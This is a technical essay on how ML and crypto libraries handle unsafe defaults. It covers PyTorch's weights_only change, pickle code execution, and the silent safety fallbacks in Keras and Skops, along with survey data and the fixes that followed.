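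PyYAML 6.0 had no default loader. In *PyYAML-6.0 Released*, Ingy dot Net (2021) announced on 13 October that every call must name one. This removed the ambiguity but broke every old call that didn't name a loader, including those that read harmless settings files. In the issue *PyYAML 6.0 load() function requires Loader argument*, people reported going back to version 5.4.1. One argued that breaking all old code was worse than breaking the 0.5% (presumably a guess) that relied on the unsafe features. A maintainer said the library had given "loud warnings" for three years, though it was closer to two years and seven months. But the official tutorial still showed the old call, and someone was still complaining about this a year later.

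Some developers made the safe choice. For example, after the monitoring tool pptop stopped working, a contributor switched it to `safe_load` and said this should have been the default anyway.

### How a pickle file runs code

A PyTorch checkpoint is normally a ZIP archive. Most of the numbers are in separate files, and a file called `data.pkl` holds the pickle instructions for turning them back into Python objects. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe how these instructions work. A pickle file is in effect a small program, and an interpreter in Python's pickle module runs it one instruction at a time. Three steps are enough to call a function:

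1. An import instruction gives the name of a function or class, and the interpreter fetches it.
2. Further instructions supply the arguments.
3. A call instruction runs the function with those arguments and keeps the result.

Loading a harmless file can also require calling functions. A class can define a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with. When a program saves an object of that class, pickle writes both into the file, and when another program loads the file, pickle calls the function to rebuild the object. For example, an array class might use a function that reads weights from a second file.

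An attacker can use the same instructions to import `os.system`, which runs shell commands, and call it with any command. The command runs during loading, so inspecting the loaded object afterwards cannot stop it. Kellas and colleagues cite malicious models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or open a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker controls the victim's computer. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, the announcement of the new default, describes an intern at ByteDance who attacked a large training cluster partly by planting exploits in checkpoints.

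With `weights_only=True`, `torch.load` uses a restricted interpreter that looks up each function or class named in the file in a fixed list, rather than importing it, and raises an error if it isn't there. *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the change that introduced the setting, permitted only simple Python values (such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries) and PyTorch's own arrays and parameters. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), developers who use the setting must first build the model in code and then load the weights into it.

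A state dict of plain arrays passes this check, but a whole model saved as a Python object fails because the file refers to the model's class. A file can also fail over a small detail, such as a training program storing its best score as a NumPy number. The checkpoint then refers to a NumPy function that rebuilds the number, and PyTorch's original list didn't include that function.

### From an option to the default

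PyTorch's maintainers made the change in stages:

| Version | Date | `torch.load(file)` with no other setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 | Late 2022 | Runs any pickle file, but the restricted loader is available |
| 2.4 | 2024 | Runs any pickle file and prints a warning |
| Nightly builds | November 2024 | Uses the restricted loader |
| 2.6 | 29 January 2025 | Uses the restricted loader |

The release post for version 2.6 (PyTorch, 2025) is dated 29 January and describes the change of default as an important security improvement that breaks backward compatibility. Kellas and colleagues date the version to November 2024, but that was when the new default reached the nightly builds, which are unfinished versions for developers who want to test changes early.

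PyTorch 2.4 warned that a malicious file could run code and that the default would change, and it recommended `weights_only=True` for any file the developer didn't fully control. The warning appeared only when a call left the setting out, so developers could also silence it by writing `weights_only=False`. DeepSpeed's *Add explicit parameters for torch.load* responded by adding the argument throughout the library. It left a to-do item to update the values to `True` "where necessary" outside the tests, which implies that many were `False`.

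An explicit `False` overrides the default, so the change in version 2.6 does not protect code in which a developer passed `False` to silence the warning. Projects that ignored the warning got the restricted loader when they upgraded, while some that acted on it may have kept the dangerous behaviour. The maintainers could have avoided this by requiring either `True` or an argument longer and more alarming than `False` to silence the warning.

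### The error and its two remedies

*Serialization semantics*, PyTorch's guide to saving and loading, gives the full text of the error. The message begins by stating that the load failed but that the file can still be loaded in one of two ways. The developer can set `weights_only=False`, which "will likely succeed" but can run arbitrary code, or keep the check and add the rejected function or class to the permitted list with `torch.serialization.add_safe_globals`. The message advises doing either only if the developer trusts the source of the file.

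This is better than tiktoken's message, which suggests a dangerous remedy without mentioning the danger. PyTorch's message also names the function or class that the loader rejected, which is useful to a developer who expected a file of weights and finds that it needs a function for opening network connections.

However, the remedy that turns off the check completely comes first, takes one word and usually works at once. Adding types to the list can take several attempts because the loader stops at the first one it doesn't recognise. In *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, a user of PyTorch's forum had already permitted one of NumPy's functions and still got the error. In *Exception when calling fit()*, RS was trying out the forecasting library NeuralProphet and kept adding types until the list was getting long, then wrote, "It seems that there is always another type to add". After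 asking several AI assistants without success, RS gave up and moved to other libraries.

PyTorch's `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` function lists the types a checkpoint needs permission for, but the error message doesn't mention it. The function can also miss types that a file builds during loading, such as NumPy's number formats, which need a different entry if the developer's version of NumPy is older than 1.25. Naming all the types in the error message would save most developers several failed attempts.

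In the RS case, NeuralProphet's training step couldn't load a checkpoint it had just written, so the file came from the user's own computer and posed no threat. `torch.save` accepts almost any Python object, including many that `torch.load` now rejects by default, and a developer may not discover this until a long training run needs to resume. A warning from `torch.save` would reach the person who decides what goes into the file and can easily convert a NumPy score to an ordinary number. Somebody who downloads the file later can only choose whether to trust it.

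PyTorch's own guide also recommends opting out, with `weights_only=False`, for old checkpoints that contain a whole model. Saving whole models was never the recommended practice, but people had been doing it for years, and their files still exist.

### What libraries did about it

As with tiktoken, many people got the error through another library and couldn't follow the message's instructions without editing that library's code. They complained to its maintainers or sent them a patch.

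Such patches are often small. In *Fix*, gimdonghui (2025) added `weights_only=False` to two calls in Coqui TTS, a speech generation library, less than two months after PyTorch 2.6 was released. The description gives compatibility as the reason and doesn't mention where the files come from. In *Fix torch checkpoint loading*, a pull request to Suno's speech model Bark, ahmetozer27 proposed the same setting. The error quoted there named only one NumPy function, which rebuilds stored numbers, so allowing that function might have been enough.

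Sometimes the person who turned off the check didn't work on the library. Nixpkgs is a large collection of packages for the Nix package manager. One change to it, *python3Packages.torchsnapshot*, rewrites a line of torchsnapshot, a library for saving training progress, so that it passes `weights_only=False`. The packager notes in a comment that torchsnapshot needs to adapt to PyTorch's change. Until its developers do so, people who install the package get a working library but no message that the check is off.

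Flair, a text analysis library, also disables the restricted loader when it loads its own models. Kellas and colleagues use it to show what happens when users press maintainers to keep old models working. It is their only example, but the patches to Coqui TTS and Bark suggest that such pressure is fairly common.

*Expose weights_only for loading checkpoints* (matsumotosan, SkafteNicki and colleagues, 2025) let users of Lightning, a library that organises PyTorch training, choose the `weights_only` setting themselves. Lightning's internal loading function had previously passed `False` unless the caller specified otherwise, which overrode PyTorch's new default. Now PyTorch's default applies to files on the user's own disk unless the user sets it. Lightning's test configuration turns this type of warning into an error, but the change added an exception for the warning about `torch.load`. The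 developers may have had a good reason, since they also test with older versions of PyTorch, but the exception also hides any call they overlooked.

For files from a web address, Lightning still uses `False` unless the user chooses a value. It records this only in a debug message, which Python normally hides, so in practice the default is silent. The default is also backwards, because a file from the internet deserves less trust than one on the user's disk. The change's edit history shows that the developers briefly set the default to `True` for web addresses before returning it to `False`.

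Other projects kept the check and extended the list. Transformers' *Add safe_globals to resume training on PyTorch 2.6* permits a few NumPy objects found in its training checkpoints, but only during the loading call, so the permission doesn't apply to other files the program opens. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* describes a function that registers the safe classes of Megatron-core, a library for training large models. In April 2026, *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* changed two scripts in ONNX Runtime, a program for running models on many kinds of hardware, to set the safe option, `weights_only=True`, explicitly wherever the installed version of PyTorch has it. This mainly helps people with versions older than 2.6. Its stated reason was that an attacker might swap a file on disk or persuade someone to resume training from a malicious one.

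These examples don't show which response is most common. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes adoption of `weights_only` as low because of compatibility concerns, but only in passing and without a count.

### How many models the restricted loader rejects

Kellas and colleagues measured how often the restricted loader causes problems. They first collected data on Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, ten times over about two years. In the last sample, March 2025, about 44.9% of these repositories contained a pickle file. Those with both pickle and the safer safetensors format had 1.7 billion downloads a month, and those with only pickle had more than 400 million. Downloads of pickle models were still rising.

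They then took the 1,500 most popular of the 4,553 pickle-only repositories and listed the functions and classes that each file would import, without running it. Of the 1,426 repositories they could analyse, 219 (15.4%) held at least one model that the restricted loader rejects with its default list. People downloaded these 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. The rejected files used only 36 different functions and classes that weren't on the list, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

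The download figure probably overstates how many people would get the error, because it counts every download of a repository, including by people whose software never opens the rejected file. Some repositories, for instance, contain a separate pickle file of training settings that isn't needed to run the model. The list of 36 also makes the problem look manageable, since PyTorch's maintainers could remove many of these errors for everyone by checking the most common entries and permitting the harmless ones.

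The study's remedy is a tool called PickleBall, which generates separate lists for each library. A developer gives it the library's source code and the class of model that the file should contain. PickleBall then finds what is needed to rebuild an object of that class. If the class defines `__reduce__`, PickleBall permits the function that method returns. Otherwise, it permits the class and its subclasses and examines the types of all their attributes. It repeats this for every new class it finds. The result is one list of names that a file may import and a much shorter list of functions that it may call. Making the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library.

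Python programs can add attributes to an object after creating it, so this analysis misses some types. When a file imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall therefore creates a harmless placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. Many flair models contain information about their training that is no longer needed, and with placeholders these models load normally. Delaying the error this way is unusual but sensible, because the unknown code still never runs.

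Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall, PyTorch's restricted loader and two scanners on 84 malicious files and 252 benign models from 16 libraries. Scanners check files against a list of functions known to be dangerous.

| Tool | Malicious files stopped (of 84) | Benign models accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (scanner) | 75 | 236 (93.7%) |
| ModelTracer (scanner) | 44 | 252 (100%) |
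| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 | 157 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 (79.8%) |

The restricted loader did much worse here than in the survey, where it handled every file in almost 85% of the repositories, because Kellas and colleagues looked for libraries with their own model classes for this test. It failed on all 95 models from four of these libraries (flair, PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO, a family of image recognition models) and loaded every model from the other twelve.

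PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models and 10 of the 14 PyAnnote models, but only 19 of the 63 YOLO models. The YOLO files often used inconsistent names for the same class. PickleBall also failed on two speech models that the restricted loader handled, because those models opened a second pickle file while running. It still rejected a fifth of benign models, which would probably lead many users to turn it off too. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

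Both restricted approaches stopped every malicious file, but this was a fairly easy test. Scanners had found 82 of the files on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners. None of the attackers seems to have designed a file to get past a list of permitted types. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that somebody might combine permitted functions into an attack, though they knew of no such attack.

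Because the restricted loader accepts either all of a library's models or none of them, the library's maintainers are the best people to fix the problem. The flair models in the test imported 34 different names, and the newer YOLO models imported 63. A maintainer could check a list of that length by hand and register it, as NVIDIA did for Megatron-core. Flair's users would then be able to load the models with the protection on, without having to make a decision about pickle.

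### Whether an error that people switch off is worth having

One objection to the new default is that developers learn to turn it off. Popular models are rarely malicious, so a developer who gets the error for one of the 219 repositories is almost certainly seeing a false alarm. Setting `weights_only=False` makes the model work, and nothing bad happens. After doing this a few times, the developer may add the setting out of habit, even when the file is malicious. The change looks weak if it is judged only by what happens after people see the error.

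But most calls now use the restricted loader without raising an error. In the survey, the other 1,207 repositories contained only files that load normally. If an attacker replaced one of those files with a malicious one, older versions of PyTorch would run the attacker's code, while version 2.6 would raise an error. That error would also be much more informative, because the same model had previously loaded normally.

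The unsafe choice is also easier to find. A plain `torch.load(file)` used to look the same whether the developer had considered the risk or never heard of it. In code that relies on version 2.6, a developer who wants the unsafe behavior has to write `weights_only=False`, so a reviewer can search for that setting and ask why it is there. PyTorch also offers TorchFix, a tool that finds calls that don't specify the setting.

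This visibility has limits, though, because somebody who only calls flair's loading function never sees the `False` in flair's source code. The environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` restores the old default without leaving a trace in the code. PyTorch provides it for people who can't edit the calls, but a line in a forgotten startup script can remove the protection from every program that relies on the default.

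The opposite variable, `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, turns on the restricted loader for every call, even where a library has passed `weights_only=False`. A company can set it on all its machines if it doesn't need models like flair's or is willing to write an allowlist for them.

On balance, the new default is a clear improvement. Most files still load without changes, and a developer who opts out is no worse off than before. PyTorch's maintainers also caused less disruption than PyYAML's because they raised an error only for files that needed more than the safe types, not for every call that left out an argument. The main weakness is that some libraries opt out in their own code, which removes the protection for users who never agreed to that. The earlier warnings did little to prevent these opt-outs and apparently encouraged DeepSpeed's.

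### Flaws in the restricted loader

Setting `weights_only=True` doesn't make a file safe. PyTorch versions before 2.6 had a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a malicious file run code even with this setting on. Users who had followed PyTorch's advice and turned it on before it became the default were still exposed.

Upgrading fixed the flaw, but not everyone could upgrade. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a developer who had to stay on an old version tried to copy ten changes from version 2.6 into it and got a series of errors. Someone replied that this wasn't worth attempting with such an old version, and that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, which they generally shouldn't do. This advice is sound but little help to people who rely on the restricted loader because they have to open untrusted files.

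A second serious flaw became public in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the restricted loader didn't properly check some of a file's instructions or its description of the stored data. A malicious checkpoint could therefore corrupt memory and potentially run code. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0. In mid-2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable, including a package of PyTorch 2.6.0.

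A list of permitted types can't prevent this kind of attack, because the file uses only types on the list and exploits a mistake in the code that handles them. In October 2025, a few months before the second flaw became public, PyTorch added a section to its documentation warning that memory corruption might still be possible and that the setting doesn't stop a file from making the program hang or crash. Researchers have also surveyed how much people trust the setting.

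### Safetensors

A file format that can't contain code avoids most of these problems. Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 for this purpose. A safetensors file has a JSON text header that describes the arrays, followed by the numbers in them. Loading the file can only read these arrays, so the library doesn't need a list of permitted types or a setting to turn the list off.

Because the format is so simple, a safetensors file can't hold everything a pickle file can, such as the whole model objects that flair and YOLO save. Their developers would have to store the weights in one file and rebuild the rest in code. Conversion also doesn't always remove the risk, because publishers often keep the old pickle file next to the new one for people with older software.

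Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), published on 8 April, announced that the foundation that hosts PyTorch would also host safetensors. traeai's summary of the post (2026), which has the same title, mentions a plan to build the format into PyTorch itself.

Pickle is still in use. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026 and ran several pickle scanners to warn users about suspicious ones. In October, *DITTO* (2026) still described pickle as widely used for exchanging models. Many of the best-known language models now come as safetensors, but people who fine-tune them sometimes add new pickle files. PyTorch's `torch.save` also still used pickle by default in version 2.13, the current version in August 2026.

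## Safety settings that Keras and Skops silently dropped

A developer who passes `weights_only=True` to `torch.load` is explicitly asking for the restricted loader. Keras and Skops (a library for saving models safely) offered similar protections, but until 2025 both dropped them for some files without telling the caller. These silent fallbacks are harder to excuse than silent guesses because the developer had already chosen the behaviour.

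Five researchers at the Politecnico di Milano reported both faults to the maintainers and described them in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They also surveyed people about how safe such settings make them feel.

### Keras and its older file format

Keras can save a complete model, including the arrangement of its layers, and restore it with a single call to `load_model`. For a standard layer, the file only needs to contain the layer's name and settings. But a Lambda layer contains Python code that the model's author wrote. Keras has to restore that code from the file, and a malicious author can put anything in it.

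Since version 2.13, Keras's `load_model` has had a `safe_mode` argument, which is `True` by default. With this setting, Keras raises an exception when a file in the current format, `.keras`, has a Lambda layer that contains saved code. Keras also opens files in an older format, HDF5, whose names usually end in `.h5`. For these, `load_model` accepted `safe_mode=True` but didn't pass it to the separate routine that read the file, and that routine restored Lambda layers without restrictions. According to the Milan researchers, Keras 3 warned that HDF5 was a legacy format but not that `safe_mode` had no effect.

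TensorFlow's reference page does describe the argument as "only applicable to the Keras v3 model format", which means `.keras` files. The CERT Coordination Center pointed out in a security warning, *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (April 2024), that Keras did not perform the check on older formats. Oligo Security, a company that sells security software, found the same gap and wrote that "all we did was read the docs". It then fed a malicious HDF5 file to two programs that call `load_model` for their users: Google's TFLite Converter, which prepares models for phones and other small devices, and Apache Beam, which processes large amounts of data. Both programs ran the code in the file. People who use them have little reason to read the documentation of a Keras function.

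The vulnerability report, OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), describes an informal test in which the reporter asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect if they loaded an HDF5 file with `safe_mode=True`. None expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. The reporter calls this anecdotal, but if security researchers misunderstand the documentation, other developers probably will too.

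The fault got its own entry in the CVE catalogue, CVE-2025-9905, in September 2025, 17 months after the CERT Coordination Center had described it. The delay may be partly because Google didn't regard the wider problem with Lambda layers as a vulnerability, since TensorFlow's security page already said that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. The CERT Coordination Center replied that a library also has an implicit security policy, made up of what its users reasonably assume. Users may assume, for example, that a model opened with a trusted library runs only that library's code. The center advised developers of AI frameworks to make their written policies and software match such assumptions.

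### Skops and files that were not ZIP archives

Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 for models made with scikit-learn, a library for methods such as decision trees and linear regression. People had usually saved these models with pickle or with joblib, which uses pickle. A `.skops` file is instead a ZIP archive with a JSON description of the model. Before loading one, a developer can get a list of the types in it that Skops doesn't trust by default, review them and pass the acceptable ones in the `trusted` argument. If the file contains any other untrusted type, Skops raises an error.

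Skops can also produce a *model card*, a document that describes a model and names its authors. When a developer creates a `Card` object from a model file, Skops opens the file to get the details. If the file was a ZIP archive, Skops used its safe reader and applied the `trusted` list. Otherwise, it switched to joblib, which can run code, and ignored the list without printing a message. As OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1925* (2026) explains, Skops chose the reader by the file's contents, not its name, so it could open a file ending in `.skops` with joblib. Creating a card could therefore run a stranger's code, which few people would expect when writing documentation.

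The first version of the report, CERT.dk's *ghsa-378x-6p4f-8jgm* (2025), says it is unclear whether the maintainers intended this, but calls it "really concerning for a library that is founded on security". They probably did intend it at first. According to the Skops *Changelog*, the first release included model cards, but the safe file format was not added until version 0.3. Early users must have saved their models in other formats, so a card that couldn't open them would have been of little use. This convenience became a security problem once Skops offered a safe format and people began to rely on it.

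GitLab's *CVE-2025-54886* (2025) dates the advisory to 7 August 2025 and rates the flaw 8.4 out of 10 for severity. The flaw affected every version before 0.13.0.

### Enforcing the setting or asking for permission

The maintainers have fixed both faults. Keras 3.11.3 passes `safe_mode` to the old reader, so the same restrictions on Lambda layers apply to both formats. Skops 0.13.0 uses joblib only if the developer sets a new argument, `allow_pickle`.

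| File in the older format | Keras 3.11.3 | Skops 0.13.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Contains no code of its own | Loads as before | Loads only with `allow_pickle=True` |
| Contains the author's code | Loads only with `safe_mode=False` | Loads only with `allow_pickle=True` |

The report to Keras had proposed a third solution: raising an error whenever a developer used `safe_mode=True` with an HDF5 file. The report's prediction that this would cause only minor compatibility problems seems optimistic, because `True` is the default and an ordinary Python function can't tell whether the caller typed a value or left it out. The error would have stopped every plain `load_model` call on an HDF5 file, even though the great majority of these files contain nothing dangerous. The Keras team's fix, like PyTorch's restricted loader, blocks only the files that need a risky feature.

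Skops couldn't easily copy this. A Lambda layer is a recognisable part of an HDF5 model, but a joblib file consists of pickle instructions, and joblib has no safe mode that accepts the `trusted` list. Skops could either stop opening such files or ask the developer first. Asking at least leaves the opt-out visible in the developer's code, as `weights_only=False` does in PyTorch. The reporter wrote the change to ask first, and the maintainers accepted it. If a developer sets both `allow_pickle=True` and a `trusted` list, the list still gives no protection when the file goes to joblib.

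The Keras repair is easier for callers but makes more work for maintainers, who must now keep two readers equally strict. The 2026 release notes in NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.14.1* list new checks on HDF5 files and, separately, the extension of those checks to legacy `.h5` models. Skops maintainers have a similar burden within their own format. According to a later edition of skops' *Changelog*, version 0.15 introduced a rule that anyone who fixes a security check in one reader must copy the fix to all older versions of that reader.

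That release also closed two similar gaps. Skops had silently used its current readers for files saved in a newer version of the format, and it now raises an error with a message to update. The `skops update` command, which converts old files, had trusted every type that a file declared. It had already come up in connection with a 2024 vulnerability because it used a blanket `trusted=True` internally. The maintainers removed that option from the loading functions in version 0.10, but the command kept trusting everything by other means until version 0.15.

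Neither repair helps people who don't upgrade. The Milan researchers counted downloads of Keras from Python's package index for three weeks in March 2025, just after version 3.9.0 had fixed a different security flaw. Version 3.9.0 was downloaded most, followed by two versions from 2023, 2.15.0 with 1.1 million downloads and 2.13.1 with 900,000. Automated systems account for many downloads, so these figures are not counts of people.

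Both 2023 versions have the `safe_mode` argument but, according to the CERT Coordination Center, don't apply it to HDF5 files. Yet the OSV entry lists only versions 3.0.0 to 3.11.2 as affected, so a tool that checks installed versions against that entry would presumably not flag 2.15.0.

### Google's security team and the Keras team

The Milan researchers first reported the Keras fault to Google's open-source security team, which had handled their earlier reports. The team marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", saying it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". A security boundary is a line that an attacker must not be able to cross, so any way across it counts as a vulnerability. The team advised against relying on `safe_mode` for that level of protection and conceded that `safe_mode` was "maybe a poor name". It added that it didn't speak for the Keras team, which might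 disagree.

The Keras team did. The researchers contacted it privately through GitHub, and it acknowledged the concern and released the fix.

Good evidence supports the security team's low opinion of `safe_mode`. Before reporting the HDF5 fault, the researchers had found two ways around the setting in the current `.keras` format. The first worked because Keras would import functions from outside the library. The Keras developers responded with a list of permitted modules, mostly Keras's own, but some functions in those modules were also dangerous, including one that switches safe mode off. The security team said it had changed its mind about `safe_mode` while dealing with this second flaw.

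Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting keras package* (2025) describes a later case, in which a layer type in Keras versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2 could load a pickle even in safe mode. According to NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.13.2*, another layer type could load a TensorFlow model from outside the file regardless of that setting. Since that release, in January 2026, Keras has raised a `ValueError` for this layer unless the developer opts out.

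When Keras loaded weights from NumPy files, it set `allow_pickle=True`, which overrode NumPy's safer default. Somebody reported this to a bug bounty site in February 2024, apparently without success. Keras's developers fixed it in January 2025 but published no advisory, so people who used such files had no particular reason to upgrade.

A developer who relied on `safe_mode` alone would have been exposed to each of these flaws in turn, so the security team was right that it isn't a dependable barrier. The HDF5 fault was still worth fixing. Finding and exploiting the flaws in the `.keras` format took skill, whereas the HDF5 reader blocked nothing. Restrictions that an expert can bypass still stop most people, as long as they are applied. The repair was also easy, because Keras already had the restrictions and only needed to apply them.

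Google explained its view to the researchers in private messages, but the developers who needed the warning saw an argument with "safe" in its name. A name that describes the effect, such as `allow_lambda_code=False`, would have implied less protection.

### What developers believed about the settings

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* surveyed people to find out how much such names reassure them. The researchers recruited participants through social media and by contacting people in universities and companies, without mentioning that the study was about security. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the researchers analysed the responses of the 53 who had loaded or shared models before. Of these, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI, nine in cybersecurity and eleven in related fields.

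Each participant saw four short scripts that load a shared model, two for Keras and two for PyTorch. The scripts in each pair had different values for the safety setting. Participants rated their comfort with each script from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for any discomfort, such as security, ethical concerns or biased data.

| Setting in the script | Average comfort (1–10) | Worried about code execution (of 53) |
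|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 |

With `safe_mode=True`, four of the nine cybersecurity specialists still worried about code execution, compared with four of the other 44 participants. Participants were partly right to feel safer, because the setting does block a real danger in `.keras` files. But more than 90% of the non-specialists no longer saw code execution as a concern, even though the researchers had just found several ways to achieve it.

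The names may explain part of the difference between the libraries. With the setting off, both scripts could run a stranger's code, yet 44 people worried about the Keras script and only 28 about the PyTorch one. `safe_mode=False` looks alarming even to someone who knows nothing about the file format, while `weights_only=False` sounds like a technical detail. One benefit of a reassuring name may therefore be that it makes the unsafe choice look unsafe. But the comparison isn't clean, because the researchers told participants that `weights_only=True` requires them to supply the model's code separately, which may have lowered their comfort for a good reason.

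The sample of 53 people is small and far from random, and the researchers describe their findings as indicative. Their statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation for the rise in comfort, especially for Keras (*p* = 3 × 10⁻⁹, against 0.005 for PyTorch), but can't show that the participants resemble other developers. Participants also saw both versions of each script, so some may have rated `True` higher because they could tell it was meant to be the better answer.

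In the survey, 39 of the 53 respondents also said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a site that scans them for threats. To see whether that comfort was justified, the researchers got permission to upload their test files to Hugging Face. Its scanners flagged the files for the HDF5 and joblib faults, and the site labelled both "Unsafe". None of the scanners supported the file format for two other Skops flaws, but one still reported "No issue", and Hugging Face's final label was "Safe". A user couldn't distinguish a file that had passed the checks from one that no scanner could check, which is much the same fault as accepting `safe_mode=True` and ignoring it.

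### Whether an ignored setting is worse than none

A safety setting that does nothing can be worse than no setting, because people may take risks they would otherwise have avoided. Whether it is worse depends on how much more risk they take and how much the setting misses.

Suppose a safety setting makes a developer feel safe enough to load *k* times as many files from strangers, but fails to stop a share *q* of the malicious ones. The setting leaves the developer worse off if *k* × *q* is greater than 1. If it misses half of the malicious files, the developer is worse off only after loading more than twice as many files. If it misses all of them, as Keras's setting did for developers who loaded only HDF5 models before version 3.11.3, any increase is harmful.

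For developers who used both formats, *q* could also have been close to 1, because attackers choose the format of their files. The gap was public from April 2024, and from then on an attacker had a strong reason to use HDF5.

The value of *k* is much less certain. The survey measured comfort, not behaviour, and nobody has shown that people load more files when their comfort rises from 4.5 to 7.8 on the scale. The survey also lacked the most relevant comparison, a script with no safety setting. Keras turns safe mode on by default, so a developer who writes a plain `load_model(file)` may never have heard of it. A developer who is unaware of safe mode will be as careful as before, so *k* is 1 and the ignored setting did no harm beyond failing to help.

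Silently dropping the setting could hurt only people who relied on it instead of another precaution. The CERT Coordination Center gave them some encouragement to do so. Its main recommendation was to upgrade to Keras 2.13 or later and make sure that `safe_mode` wasn't set to `False`. It mentioned running models in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do less damage, only for older versions. It also advised users to switch to the new file format, but a developer who followed the main recommendation and kept loading HDF5 files could have stopped using a working sandbox and relied on a setting that had no effect on those files.

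The argument is stronger for Skops. Developers who call `joblib.load` themselves have chosen a tool with well-known risks, while those who use Skops have often chosen it to avoid those risks. Some will have reviewed a file's types and written a `trusted` list, which the library then discarded. The claim is therefore plausible for people who depended on these protections, but unproven for the average Keras user.

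But the case for raising an error doesn't depend on *k*. If a developer explicitly asks for a protection that the library can't provide, an error is hardly ever a false alarm, because the developer has already said that the protection matters. A library can tell explicit requests from defaults by using `None` as the default value. Keras could then have raised an error for an explicit `safe_mode=True` on an HDF5 file and printed a warning when the call omitted the argument, without breaking old programs. That would have been a reasonable stopgap until the old reader could enforce the setting.

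MLflow, a program for tracking experiments and storing models, handles a similar limit openly. It can store scikit-learn models with Skops, but it still needs pickle for SHAP explainers, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Its documentation says that using Skops only for the model inside an explainer wouldn't make the whole explainer safe, and tells users to load explainers only from sources they trust. MLflow also has a setting, `MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION=false`, that forbids models from running code and prevents explainers from loading.

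## Experiments on defaults, documentation and warnings in cryptographic libraries

The survey about Keras and PyTorch only measured how safe people felt. Researchers studying cryptographic libraries have tested more directly how safely developers program, by randomly assigning them to different libraries and checking the code they wrote. The tasks don't involve machine learning, but the libraries differ in ways that machine learning libraries also do. Some pick an unsafe default, some make the developer choose, and one prints a warning.

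Encryption suits this kind of experiment because insecure code usually works. A developer who encrypts a file badly can still decrypt it, so every test passes and the mistake goes unnoticed until an attacker reads the file. An expert can see the mistake in the code, though, so researchers can score each program separately for function and security.

In a message to a web standards mailing list, Barnes (2013) summarised a study of around 12,000 Android apps, 88% of which made at least one bad cryptographic choice. The list of bad choices begins with ECB, an insecure way of encrypting, "because it's the BouncyCastle default", referring to a popular Java library. A count like this can't establish that defaults cause the mistakes, since developers who choose a library with poor defaults may also be less careful in general, an explanation that random assignment rules out.

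### PyCrypto's insecure default

AES, the standard encryption method, encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes, or about 16 English letters. A *mode of operation* is the rule for applying it to longer messages. ECB, the simplest mode, encrypts each block separately with the same key, so identical blocks of text give identical encrypted blocks. If a file has one block per patient and most blocks contain "negative", a thief without the key can see which patients have a different result. Better modes mix in an *initialization vector* (IV), a fresh value for each message, so that the same text is encrypted differently each time.

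PyCrypto was long the most popular general-purpose encryption library for Python. If a developer called `AES.new(key)` without specifying a mode, the library used ECB without a message, and its documentation didn't warn against this.

PyCryptodome, a replacement for PyCrypto, has no default mode. According to PyCryptodome's *Compatibility with PyCrypto*, `AES.new(key)` now fails, and a developer who wants ECB must write `AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)`. This broke an old call in pySim, a program for working with SIM cards. Osmocom's *Change in pysim* fixed the call by adding `AES.MODE_ECB`, the mode PyCrypto had used by default. pySim appears to encrypt only a single block at that point, so ECB was probably the right choice, and the choice is now explicit in the code.

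Other libraries still have silent defaults of this kind. Trail of Bits' *Carelessness versus craftsmanship in cryptography* (2026) describes two widely used ones, aes-js and pyaes, that let developers use a mode called CTR without giving an IV. Both then supply the number 1. In CTR mode, the library uses the key and the IV to generate a stream of random-looking bits *s*. It combines this stream with the message *m* by an operation written ⊕, which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. If the IV is always 1, two messages encrypted with the same key share the same stream, and an eavesdropper can cancel it out:

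(*m*₁ ⊕ *s*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *s*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂

Somebody who knows or guesses one message can then read the other without the key. The introductory documentation for pyaes presents calling the function without an IV as normal use, so even developers who copy the official example get the flaw.

### Green and Smith's principles

In the 2016 paper *Developers are Not the Enemy!*, the cryptographer Matthew Green and the security researcher Matthew Smith objected to what they described as a common assumption among designers of cryptographic libraries, that software developers are experts who should know better. They argued that ordinary developers can't be expected to know cryptography and that libraries should suit them anyway.

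They proposed ten principles, which H-BRS's *Usable Crypto APIs* lists with short explanations. Three of them bear directly on ambiguous calls:

- Defaults should be safe and never ambiguous.
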